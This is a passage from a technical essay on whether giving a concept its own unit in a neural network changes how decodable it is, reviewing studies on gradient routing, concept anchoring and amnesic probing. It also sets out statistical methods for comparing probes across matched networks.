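They reserved one unit of the residual stream for the word "California" in a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers. Whenever the next token was " California", with its leading space, they blocked the gradient for every other unit of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, they compared the reserved unit's axis with each token's row in the output matrix. The best match was " California", followed by variants of the word and then by tokens such as " Oregon", " Colorado" and " Texas", which they had not routed. Adding a single number to the unit steered the model towards text about California.

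This shows that the unit has a strong output weight to "California", which is the property that matters for the logit lens and direct logit attribution. It doesn't show that the unit is active only when a text is about California. The experiment also didn't compare probes on this model with probes on an ordinary one, where the concept may be just as decodable.

The related tokens illustrate what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once routing has created a useful unit for some examples, the unit also reduces errors on similar examples that the researchers didn't route, so training puts less pressure on the other units to learn the same thing. If this is right, researchers could create a concept unit without labelling every occurrence of the concept. But the unit might then respond to a broader concept than intended, such as American states instead of California.

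### Anchoring a concept with a few labels

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, act on the activations themselves. They trained small autoencoders to reconstruct colours from their red, green and blue values, using a middle layer of four or five units. Each network scales the activations of this layer to a vector $\hat z$ of length 1. To place red on unit 1, whose axis is $v=(1,0,0,0)$, they minimised

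$$\lVert x-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda_{\text{sep}}\,\Omega_{\text{sep}}+\lambda_{\text{red}}\,\ell\,(1-\hat z\cdot v).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $\Omega_{\text{sep}}$, is the average of $(\hat z_i\cdot\hat z_j)^{100}$ over pairs of colours in a batch, and it keeps different colours from crowding together. The third, the anchor, pulls only colours with a red label ($\ell=1$) towards unit 1, and is 0 when the colour lies exactly on the axis.

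About 83 of the 96,064 training examples had a red label. The labels were deliberately noisy, so even pure red had only an 8% chance of getting one each time it appeared. The ratio makes the method look less dependent on labels than it is, because the training examples seem to be repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours. Each colour would then appear about 190 times, and pure red alone would get about 15 of the labels. The result shows that few labels per pass can be enough for an easy concept, but it doesn't show how many "France" would need.

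With the anchor alone, unit 1 was not a dedicated red unit. Cyan, the opposite of red, also depended on it, much as the toy model of superposition stored concepts in pairs of opposites. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore trained a second kind of network with two extra terms that apply to every colour:

$$\hat z_1^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max(0,-\hat z_1).$$

The first pushes all colours off unit 1, and the second pushes them away from the unit's negative side. Both are strong early in training to clear the unit. They then weaken, and the anchor moves red into the cleared space.

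They tested the networks by removing red in two ways. Suppression subtracts some or all of a colour's activation along the red direction. Weight ablation sets every weight into and out of unit 1 to zero before the activations are rescaled. The table shows how much each method raised the squared reconstruction error, which was 0.00 for both colours before either was applied.

| Network | Removal | Increase for red | Increase for cyan |
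|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Anchor only | Weight ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Anchor, with unit 1 cleared for red | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Anchor, with unit 1 cleared for red | Weight ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 |

A random colour would give an expected error of 0.33 for pure red, so after weight ablation the decoder reproduced red essentially no better than chance. Suppression spared cyan even in the anchor-only network, apparently because it acted only on positive values along the red direction.

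The four results for the anchor-only network show that a concept can be decodable from a unit that is not dedicated to it. A probe could recognise red by applying a cut-off to unit 1, because red is at the positive end and cyan is at the negative end. But removing the unit shows that it is not dedicated to red.

The two kinds of network differed in architecture as well as in the extra terms. The one with a cleared unit had five units in its middle layer instead of four, and an additional hidden layer on each side. The fifth unit was probably important, because scaling the activations to length 1 leaves four units with three degrees of freedom, just enough for colours that vary in red, green and blue. Reserving one of the four for red would have left too little room for the others.

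The results also come from the best of 60 training runs, chosen partly for how selectively the removal worked. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after removal. For weight ablation, the $R^2$ was 0.98 in the chosen network but averaged 0.86 over all 60 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Suppression was more reliable, with an average $R^2$ of 0.95.

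These tests compare the same network before and after removal. They don't include a matched network without the anchor, so they can't show whether anchoring made red easier to decode. Fraser and Wielopolski expect anchoring to help a network learn the anchored concept, and they hypothesise that it leads to less entangled representations that generalise better, but they haven't tested this. They also haven't applied the method to a language model, where labels for a concept would be more subjective and they would have to choose which layers to anchor.

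### Localised attention is something else

A method can also make a language model more "localist" without giving it concept units. Diederich (2025), in *AILA*, added a penalty to the attention mechanism, which determines how much each position in a text draws on the others. The penalty divides the positions into blocks and adds up the sizes of the query and key weights for each block $i$ in each attention head $h$:

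$$\sum_{h,i}\alpha_i^{(h)}\left(\lVert W_{Q,i}^{(h)}\rVert+\lVert W_{K,i}^{(h)}\rVert\right).$$

The penalty is meant to concentrate attention within blocks, which in the experiment were windows of five neighbouring positions. A concept such as France can occur in any window, so a model could fully satisfy the penalty and still spread France over all its units.

Diederich trained small two-layer models on Wikipedia text and measured the entropy of their attention, which is lower when attention is more concentrated. It was 5.36 bits at the most localist setting and 7.18 bits with the penalty off, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 41 and 145 positions. Even the most localist model therefore attended to far more than one window. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was also higher, at 8.51 against 4.66. An intermediate setting matched the ordinary model's perplexity,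 but its attention was hardly more concentrated, with an entropy of 7.14 bits. About 84% of next-word predictions were exactly right, which looks implausibly good for such a small model, so even these comparisons need caution. Diederich did not train any concept probes.

### Removing the unit and probing again

Researchers can test whether a concept depends on its unit by deleting the unit, training a new probe on the rest of the layer, and measuring how well that probe detects the concept. The probe has to be new because an existing one may have relied only on the deleted unit. If units 1 and 2 both track France perfectly, for example, a probe that reads only unit 1 fails when that unit is deleted, but a new probe can read France from unit 2 just as well.

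In the 4,096-unit example, a concept can still be decoded from the other units even when its own unit predicts it almost as accurately as possible. Suppose France's direction has a weight of 0.9 on its own unit, and the rest of its length is spread evenly over the other 4,095. A cut-off on the France unit alone gives 96.4% accuracy, close to the maximum of 97.7%. If someone deletes that unit, the best possible probe on the remaining units still has 81% accuracy.

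A mean-difference probe on the remaining units would reach only 55% with 100 training examples, but 76% with 10,000. A researcher who used the smaller set might wrongly conclude that those units didn't encode France. A low score after removal is therefore convincing only if the probe had enough data to find a weak, distributed code.

Removing a concept can also leave a trace because its absence is informative, as with the half of the digit autoencoder that lacked digits 0–4. In the colour networks, most of red's activation is on unit 1, so its activations on the other units may be unusually small before rescaling. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that someone could use this to detect the missing concept, and they expect red to have left a lasting imprint on the other units. But they did not train a new decoder after removing red, so their results show only that the original decoder can no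 longer produce red, not whether red is still decodable.

Cloud and colleagues ran a related test on language models, in which they retrained the model itself after the deletion. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers in a model trained on children's stories, and routed words typical of stories about trees and forests to these neurons. Deleting the neurons made the model much worse at such stories. Deleting the same extra neurons from a control model without routing had almost no effect. They then trained the routed model on 64 such stories to see how easily it could recover.

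In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They deleted the neurons, repaired the general damage with a little ordinary training, and then retrained the model on two texts about hazardous biology. Its loss on other such texts remained 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the first figure only to 0.171, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

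A concept could still be decodable even when the loss is higher. In the story model, the masks for some words had negative values, so training pushed the original neurons to predict those words less well while the new neurons learned to predict them. Deleting the new neurons might then leave a model that represents trees but gives the word "tree" a low logit, much like the models that learned to keep a word secret. Cloud and colleagues found preliminary evidence against this possibility, because the routed model also did worse on unrouted words in those stories. Training a new probe on the remaining activations would test the possibility directly.

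### When the network does not use what remains

Finding the concept with a new probe doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses the grammatical properties that probes can find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

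Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This is so high because the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
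| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's word predictions much more than removing random directions did, so the word-prediction layer seems to rely on that information. Removing phrase boundaries did no damage, although a probe could decode them well. Across six properties, decodability had almost no correlation with how much removing the property mattered. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them by the last one.

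The result also depends on the task. With the word hidden, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends by 1.5, slightly more than the random controls did. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when guessing a word from context.

The number of repetitions shows that these concepts were far from having a dedicated unit. A single direction could represent whether a word starts a phrase, since the label is yes-or-no, but a linear probe failed only after 18 rounds of removal. Deleting only the best direction or the best unit would have left the property decodable. A nonlinear probe might have decoded it even after the last round, since the method removes only linear information.

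Leavitt and Morcos note that deleting a single unit can appear harmless because other units duplicate it, and they cite Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in which removing the sentiment unit had equivocal effects. If France remains decodable after its unit is deleted, researchers could remove the remaining linear information about France and test whether this harms the network's predictions about France more than removing random directions does. If it does, the network was probably using that information, and the unit was only part of its code for France.

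## How many examples and networks a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains two matched networks, one with a France unit and one without, and a probe for France is right on 92% of test texts in the first and 90% in the second. How to interpret this two-point difference depends on four counts, each of which controls a different error.

| Count | Error that a larger number reduces |
|---|---|
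| Texts for training the probe | The probe's weights are far from the best ones |
| Texts for testing the probe | The probe was lucky or unlucky with the test texts |
| Concepts | France is unusual among concepts |
| Independently trained networks | One training run is unusual among runs |

A large number in one row can't make up for a small number in another. A million test texts will give a very precise score, but the probe may still be badly fitted, or the two networks may differ for reasons unrelated to the France unit.

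### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a probe's score on new texts against the number of texts it was fitted to. Researchers draw one by fitting the same kind of probe to, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 texts, with several random draws at each size, and scoring every probe on the same test texts. The right end of the curve shows roughly how well the best probe of that kind can do, and the slope shows how hard that probe is to find from fewer texts.

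Two networks' accuracy curves can cross as the number of texts grows. Suppose that in the 4,096-unit example the France unit has a signal of 1.5, the distributed code has a signal of 2, and each network is tested with whichever of the single-unit and mean-difference probes does better on it. The France unit gives 93% accuracy from 100 texts and doesn't improve with more. The distributed code gives 72% from 100 texts but overtakes the France unit at about 1,300.

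Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give an extreme case in which the label depends on whether certain bits in a string of $d$ bits add up to an odd number. One representation is the label with some random errors, so a probe does fairly well with very few examples but can't improve with more. The other is the raw string, which is useless at first but lets a probe learn the rule exactly from somewhat more than $d$ examples.

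They also found crossings in practice. The table shows their results for recognising handwritten digits from three representations. The loss is the average of $-\log p$ for the correct label.

| Representation | Loss with 60 examples | Loss with 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer of a photo classifier | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
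| Middle layer of an autoencoder trained on digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |

The autoencoder is the best of the three with 60 examples and the worst with 31,936. Whitney and colleagues therefore propose choosing a target loss $\varepsilon$ and asking what it costs to reach it. If $L(n)$ is the expected loss after training on $n$ examples, their two measures are

$$\min\{n: L(n)\le\varepsilon\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\,L(n)-\varepsilon\big).$$

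The sample complexity (left) is the number of examples a probe needs to reach the target, as in the table's last column. The surplus description length (right) also counts how poorly the probe did with fewer examples. When no probe reaches the target, both measures give only a lower bound. For the digits, the surplus was 261 for the photo classifier, 1,837 for the pixels and at least 1,705 for the autoencoder, so this measure can't yet rank the last two.

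The ranking can still depend on the target loss $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.75$, the autoencoder needs at most 60 examples and the photo classifier needs more, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the photo classifier needs fewer than the autoencoder. However, a target loss is easier to justify than a sample size, because a researcher can say in advance how good a France detector has to be.

### Description length

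Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, summarize a learning curve as one number, the description length. This is the number of bits that a sender who knows all the labels needs to transmit them to a receiver who has only the activations. The sender needs fewer bits if the labels are easy to predict from the activations.

In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks that end at examples $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$. With $K$ possible labels, each label in the first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block, so the total is

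$$t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels for France. If a probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9 after training on 100 examples, the message uses 100 bits for the first 100 labels and about 0.15 bits for each of the other 900, or 237 bits in total. If the probe predicts at chance until it has trained on 500 examples and then does equally well, the message takes 576 bits, even though the final accuracy is the same.

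The variational version sends the probe's weights explicitly. Its length is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on beforehand and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the cost of the probe, which is low if its weights don't have to be precise, and the second is the cost of the labels.

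Voita and Titov tested both versions on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tags and random control tags. On the embedding layer, their probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online message was much longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173. Description length was also more stable than accuracy across the probe's random seeds. With one seed, the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another it was less accurate (97.38% against 97.48%). The description lengths clearly separated the two layers for all five seeds.

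Whether a dedicated unit affects description length depends on the probe used to compute it. If the probe is rotationally invariant, the description length is too, so a dedicated unit makes no difference. But the variational probe in this study could drop input units, which should give a shorter description length for a concept with its own unit. For the real tags, it kept 664 of layer 1's 1,024 units. That doesn't look like a small dedicated block, although 45 tags might need a fair number of units anyway.

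Description length still depends on sample size. When Whitney and colleagues calculated it for the same task, ELMo's embedding layer had the shortest description length with 461 examples and the longest with 474,838. A description length is therefore only comparable with others calculated from the same number of examples, and the curve it is calculated from is worth publishing too.

### Choosing a training size in advance

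Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, try to estimate from a small pilot study how many training examples are needed to compare two probes. Learning theory gives an upper bound on how far a fitted probe's accuracy is likely to be from that of the best probe of its kind, and the bound shrinks as the training set grows. If the two probes have accuracies $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the pilot, the method picks a training set large enough to bring the bound down to $|R_1-R_2|/2$, so that fitting errors are unlikely to reverse the ranking.

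For predicting a sentence's tense from BERT and from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the method's recommendations ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples, depending on the size of the pilot. But 16,384 training examples and 4,096 test examples were enough to detect the difference reliably. The worst recommendation came from a pilot that happened to show a difference of only 0.9 points, while the other pilots showed 3 to 5.

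The calculation also contains a counting error. A probe with $D+1$ weights of 32 bits each can take $2^{32(D+1)}$ forms, but Zhu and colleagues count $2^{32}(D+1)$. For $D=4{,}096$, they conclude that 40,000 examples guarantee a bound of 0.05. With the correct count, the same guarantee requires about 73 million examples, which no probing study could collect. Their advice to run a pilot still seems sound, as does their warning about "collapsed" comparisons, where the two probes don't really differ and more data won't help. To set the training size, I'd trust a measured learning curve more than this bound.

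### Telling 90% from 92%

Now take the two fitted probes as given and ask how many test texts can tell their accuracies apart. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a formula for comparing two language models that works for probes as well. To detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result) at the 5% level, the number of test texts must be

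$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{V}{\delta^2}.$$

If each probe has its own independent test texts, $V$ is the sum of the two scores' variances. For accuracies of 90% and 92%, $V = 0.9\times0.1+0.92\times0.08=0.1636$, so $n$ is about 3,210 for each network.

With 200 texts each, the 95% interval on the difference is about ±5.6 points, and the chance of detecting the real difference is about 11%. Any significant result would also exaggerate the difference, because the measured gap would have to be at least 5.6 points, nearly three times the true one. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) describe this exaggeration in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* and argue that it is common in language research. On a sentiment benchmark with 1,821 test sentences, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.02 points for the comparison to have 80% power. Papers that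 claimed an improvement on that benchmark had reported an average gain of 0.57 points.

A matched pair allows a better test because both networks can process the same texts. Only the texts on which exactly one probe is right provide evidence about which probe is better. If their share of all texts is $\psi$, then $V=\psi-\delta^2$.

| Share of texts on which exactly one probe is right | Shared test texts needed |
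|---|---|
| 16.4% | 3,210 |
| 6% | 1,170 |
| 2% | 385 |

The first row applies if the probes' errors are unrelated, and the last row applies if the better probe is right on every example the other gets right. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses the same two limits for a pair of medical tests. A pilot can show where a matched pair falls between these limits.

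The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's. If only the first probe is right on $b$ texts and only the second on $c$, it calculates

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

which is significant at the 5% level above 3.84. In the middle row of the table, we'd expect about 70 disagreements, split 47 to 23, for a value of 8.2. Software often offers an exact conditional version, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that it needs considerably more data than the simple version above.

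These calculations assume that the test texts are independent. Texts written from one template, or about one news story, tend to be easy or hard together. When Miller accounted for this grouping in a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error tripled. Such a test set contains as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions. Researchers should therefore resample or average whole templates, and put all the texts from one template in either the training data or the test data.

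McNemar's test also doesn't measure how the result would vary with different training texts. A new draw of 100 texts gives two new probes, which might rank in the opposite order, so a comparison at small training sizes needs many draws.

### When no difference is found

With 200 texts per network, a researcher could find no significant difference even if the France unit affects decodability. If both probes scored exactly 91%, the 95% interval for the difference would still run from about −5.6 to 5.6 points, so the data would be compatible with a five-point advantage for either network. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or noisy to find one.

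To claim that two networks are equal, researchers have to specify the smallest difference that would matter. If it is 2 points, they run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of −2 or lower and one to rule out 2 or higher. At the 5% level, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and 2. If both probes have a true accuracy of 90%, an 80% chance of success takes about 3,850 independent test texts per network, or about 1,285 shared texts if the probes disagree on 6% of them. Showing that two networks are equal within 2 points takes slightly more texts than detecting a 2-point difference.

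Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, which compared how human neurons responded in different stories, instead used a formula that calculates the margin from the number of trials. With 20 trials per story, a 5% error rate and 80% power, the margin is 0.93 standard deviations, which most people would call a large effect. Because the margin widens as the number of trials falls, claiming equality is no harder with a small study than with a large one.

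### Networks as replicates

So far we have compared two fixed networks, but the interesting claim is usually about a training method, for example that anchoring France to a unit makes France easier to decode. Two networks trained with the same method won't have exactly the same decodability if they start from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and often the order of the training data. Fraser and Wielopolski's colour networks, for instance, differed a good deal from run to run in how selectively weight ablation removed red.

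Suppose the true difference in accuracy within a matched pair varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each pair gets its own $n$ test texts. The average difference over $J$ pairs then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+V/n}{J}}.$$

Adding test texts reduces only $V/n$. I don't know of a measurement of $\sigma$ for networks with and without dedicated units, so I assume 1.5 points in the table. I also assume 6% disagreement between the probes.

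| Matched pairs | Test texts per pair | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,170 | 1.66 | Impossible to calculate |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.50 | Impossible to calculate |
| 5 | 1,170 | 0.74 | ±2.1 |
| 10 | 1,170 | 0.53 | ±1.2 |

Going from 1,170 to 100,000 test texts barely reduces the standard error. With only one pair of networks, the researcher couldn't estimate the standard error at all, since a single difference gives no information about $\sigma$. An interval calculated from the test texts alone would be about ±0.15 points in the second row, but it would describe only those two networks. Under the table's assumptions, about eight pairs give 80% power to detect a 2-point effect, and about eight are also enough for an equivalence test with a 2-point margin if there is no effect.

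Miller makes the same argument about groups of questions. If the answers in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation, however many questions it contains. Similarly, all the texts that pass through one network share the random effects of that network's training.

Replicates must be separately trained networks, so checkpoints from one training run or layers of one network don't count. Neither do the seeds in Voita and Titov's study, which changed the probe while ELMo stayed the same. Giving both networks in a pair the same initial weights and data order is worthwhile because it may reduce $\sigma$, but they still count as only one pair. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 replicates for each setting of their selectivity penalty, though their networks were small image classifiers. Pretraining eight pairs of large language models would be far too expensive for most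 researchers, which is a good reason to run this experiment on small ones.

### Several layers and many concepts

A researcher who tests 20 layers and reports the one with the largest difference has 20 chances to find a difference by luck. If the tests were independent and the networks didn't really differ, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 64%. Neighbouring layers of a transformer share most of the residual stream, so the true probability is lower, but still well above 5%. The simplest remedy is to fix the layer in advance. Another is to use the validation data to choose the best layer separately in each network, and then use only the chosen layers on the test data.

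If a study tests many concepts and makes claims about individual ones, such as "France is easier to decode but Spain is not", the researcher has to correct for the number of tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections and applies them to every comparison. Holm's method compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false claim below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false claims among those made, which is more useful for a long list of candidates.

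If the claim is about concepts in general, the tested concepts are a sample. Testing a thousand more texts about France won't show whether the result holds for sarcasm. If the effect has a standard deviation of 4 points across concepts, testing 16 concepts leaves a standard error of 1 point from that source alone. A simple analysis averages the difference over concepts within each pair of networks, then calculates an interval from those averages. That interval applies to new training runs, but only for the concepts tested. To cover new concepts as well, researchers can resample both the pairs and the concepts, or fit a model with random effects for both.

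### Ceilings

Having enough texts, networks and concepts doesn't help if every score is close to 100%. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, had this problem with OpenCoder-1.5B, a 24-layer language model for code. For each of 164 Python constructs, Wilam trained a linear probe on the residual stream of one layer. The probe for the "for" loop had to separate prompts in which "for" begins a loop from prompts in which the word has another role, such as in a comment.

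Median accuracy was 99.8% at the first saved checkpoint, after 4.19 billion tokens of training, and 99.9% at the end, after about two trillion. At every trained checkpoint examined, 145 to 148 of the 164 constructs reached 99%, and the lowest accuracy for any construct was 90.2%. These scores are no use for ranking the constructs or tracking them through training. AUROC, with a median of 1.000, was no more useful, and neither was a harder task, separating "for" in a loop from "for" in a comprehension (a compact way to build a list).

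For a matched pair, accuracy near the ceiling also makes equivalence too easy to show. Two probes at 99.8% will pass a 2-point equivalence test with few texts, although one might have needed 50 training examples and the other 5,000. Learning curves and description lengths can still separate the two networks. The margin of Wilam's probes, which is the distance of a new prompt from the probe's boundary, also changed, rising from 13.8 to 16.5 during training and then falling to 14.8. But a margin can grow merely because the activations or the probe's weights grow, so comparing margins between networks requires care.

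Wilam prefers to read the neurons directly. For each of the model's 147,456 neurons, the profile of a construct is the average activation when the word has its role minus the average when it doesn't, in units of that neuron's ordinary spread. To find out how much of a profile is noise, Wilam generated the prompts twice, with new names and surroundings, and compared the two profiles. If the cosine between them is $c$, the noise unit is

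$$d=\sqrt{2(1-c)}.$$

The median cosine was 0.986, so $d$ is about 0.17. Dividing any other difference between profiles by $d$ expresses it in noise units. For example, a typical construct's profile moved by 8.56 noise units between the first two checkpoints.

This unit is too small to serve as a margin of error, as Wilam acknowledges. The 720 prompts in each set come from eight basic code patterns, and both draws used the same eight, so the difference between the draws doesn't include the effect of choosing other patterns. Wilam resampled the patterns to get intervals, but with only eight patterns, even those intervals were clearly too narrow for 33 of the 188 constructs in the full set.

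The study's untrained baseline is worth copying. Wilam ran the same prompts through the same architecture with random weights. The median probe accuracy was 65.3% on the residual stream and 80.2% on the neurons, which Wilam probed for 31 constructs. A probe that scores 80% on neurons may therefore be using only information that the prompts and the architecture provide. A baseline with shuffled labels gave 50%, so it would not have revealed this. The two profiles of a construct also agreed much less in the untrained model, with a cosine of about 0.71.

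A profile locates a construct but doesn't measure how decodable it is. The profile for the "for" loop was far from that of a dedicated unit, since the strongest 5% of neurons, more than 7,000, accounted for only about half of the profile's squared size. The study used 569,270 prompts but only one trained model, and Wilam notes that a second model is still needed.

### A protocol for a matched pair

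*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a protocol for comparing language models. The protocol combines paired comparisons, a test on two samples from the same model, effects of known size, and equivalence margins fixed in advance. These elements also suit a comparison of networks with and without a France unit.

1. Write down the claim before training anything. It should name the concepts, the layer, the probes, the training sizes and the smallest difference that matters, such as 2 points of accuracy at 1,000 examples.

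2. Choose the control. It should have the same size, data, labels and extra training on France as the other network, but no requirement to put France in a particular place.

3. Train three or four pilot pairs. Use them to estimate how much the difference varies between pairs and how often the two probes disagree, then calculate the numbers of pairs and test texts. So few pairs give only a rough estimate of the variation, so round up.

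4. Train the main pairs from new seeds, with the same initial weights and data order within each pair where the design allows it. Check in every network whether the France unit formed and what else it responds to. Keep the runs in which it failed, because dropping them would favour the method.

5. Write the test texts from many templates and run the same texts through all the networks. Split them by template into training, validation and test sets. If texts about France are rare in the test set, plan around the number of positives instead of the total.

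6. At each training size, draw several training sets and fit an L2 probe on all units, an L1 probe and a single-unit probe. Record the logit of "France" on the same texts. Repeat the probes with control labels and on untrained copies of both architectures.

7. Look at the pilot's learning curves for a ceiling. If both networks are above about 99% at the planned size, switch to the number of examples needed to reach a fixed accuracy, or write harder negative texts. Make this decision before looking at the main pairs.

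8. Test the analysis itself. Comparing control networks with other control networks should show no average difference. Strengthening the France signal by a known amount in copies of the control's activations should produce a difference of about the right size.

9. Reduce each pair to one difference per concept and probe, and calculate the intervals across pairs. Call the networks different if the 95% interval excludes zero, and equivalent if the 90% interval lies inside the margin. Both can be true of a small but real effect. If neither is, the result is undecided.

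10. Apply Holm's correction across all the concepts, layers and probes for which there is a separate claim. Publish the difference for every pair, the full learning curves and the comparisons that showed nothing.

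## How a concept's frequency affects the comparison

A matched pair compares the same concept in two networks. Researchers can much more easily take one existing network and compare the concepts that have a unit with those that don't, but the two groups probably differ in how common their concepts are. A difference in either training frequency or prevalence can be mistaken for an effect of the unit. Training frequency is how often a concept occurs in the data that the network learned from. Prevalence is the share of positive examples in the data that researchers use to train or test a probe. The two can differ widely. For example, France might come up in one training text in a thousand but in half of a probe's test texts.

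### Which concepts get a unit to themselves

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, each artificial concept $x_i$ is absent with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the concepts into fewer units, rebuilds them as $x'_i$, and learns to minimise the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on concept $i$ counts. In one version, ten concepts compete for five neurons, and each concept is three quarters as important as the one before it.

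| How often each concept is present (approximate) | Neurons with one concept each | Use of the other neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | None left |
| 20–50% | 3 | Three concepts in two neurons |
| 15% | 2 | Five concepts in three neurons |
| 12% | 1 | Six concepts in four neurons |
| 5–8% | 0 | Eight concepts in five neurons |
| 4% or less | 0 | A pair of neurons for each concept |

Each row describes the best of 1,000 trained networks. The most important concepts kept their own neurons longest as all the concepts became rarer. But the ten concepts were equally common within each run, so the table doesn't show what happens when one concept is more common than the others.

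One small experiment varied how often a single concept appeared. A network stored five equally important concepts in two dimensions, and when each was present 5% of the time, it arranged them as a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one concept more common, the directions of the other four moved away from it, which reduced their interference with it. When they made it rarer, its neighbours moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best arrangement dropped it and stored the other four as two pairs of opposite directions.

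We can work out how frequency and importance combine when two concepts compete for one unit. Suppose they are present independently, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the unit stores only concept 1, the network has to make a constant guess for concept 2, and the expected loss is

$$I_2\left(\frac{p_2}{3}-\frac{p_2^2}{4}\right).$$

For a rare concept, this is close to $I_2p_2/3$, so halving its frequency lowers the value of storing it about as much as halving its importance does.

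The unit can also store both concepts as opposites, one positive and one negative. A ReLU at the output then recovers either one perfectly when it is alone. (*Superposition as Lossy Compression*, a 2025 paper, describes this ReLU as essential, because it suppresses small interference.) When both are present, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two strengths, for an expected loss of $p_1p_2(I_1+I_2)/6$. Storing concept 1 alone is better than sharing if

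$$p_1\left(1+\frac{I_1}{I_2}\right)>2-1.5\,p_2.$$

If concept 2 is very rare, the right-hand side is close to 2. A concept ten times as important as the other then gets the unit to itself if it is present in more than about 18% of inputs. At 5%, the two concepts share the unit. These numbers don't carry over to language models, which have thousands of units and far more concepts. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over. But the general tendency for common and important concepts to get units first seems likely enough that a comparison should allow for it.

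### Common concepts may be easier to decode anyway

More frequent concepts can also be easier to decode when no dedicated unit is involved. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a linear map from a model's middle-layer activation for the subject, such as "France", to its final activation just before it names the object, such as "Paris". They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and measured the map's causality, their term for how often the model switched to the intended object.

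They also counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. In the language model OLMo-7B, a relation's average count correlated with causality at 0.82. Causality averaged above 0.9 once a relation's pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Reaching the threshold early or late in training made no difference, so the number of occurrences seems to matter more than their share of the data.

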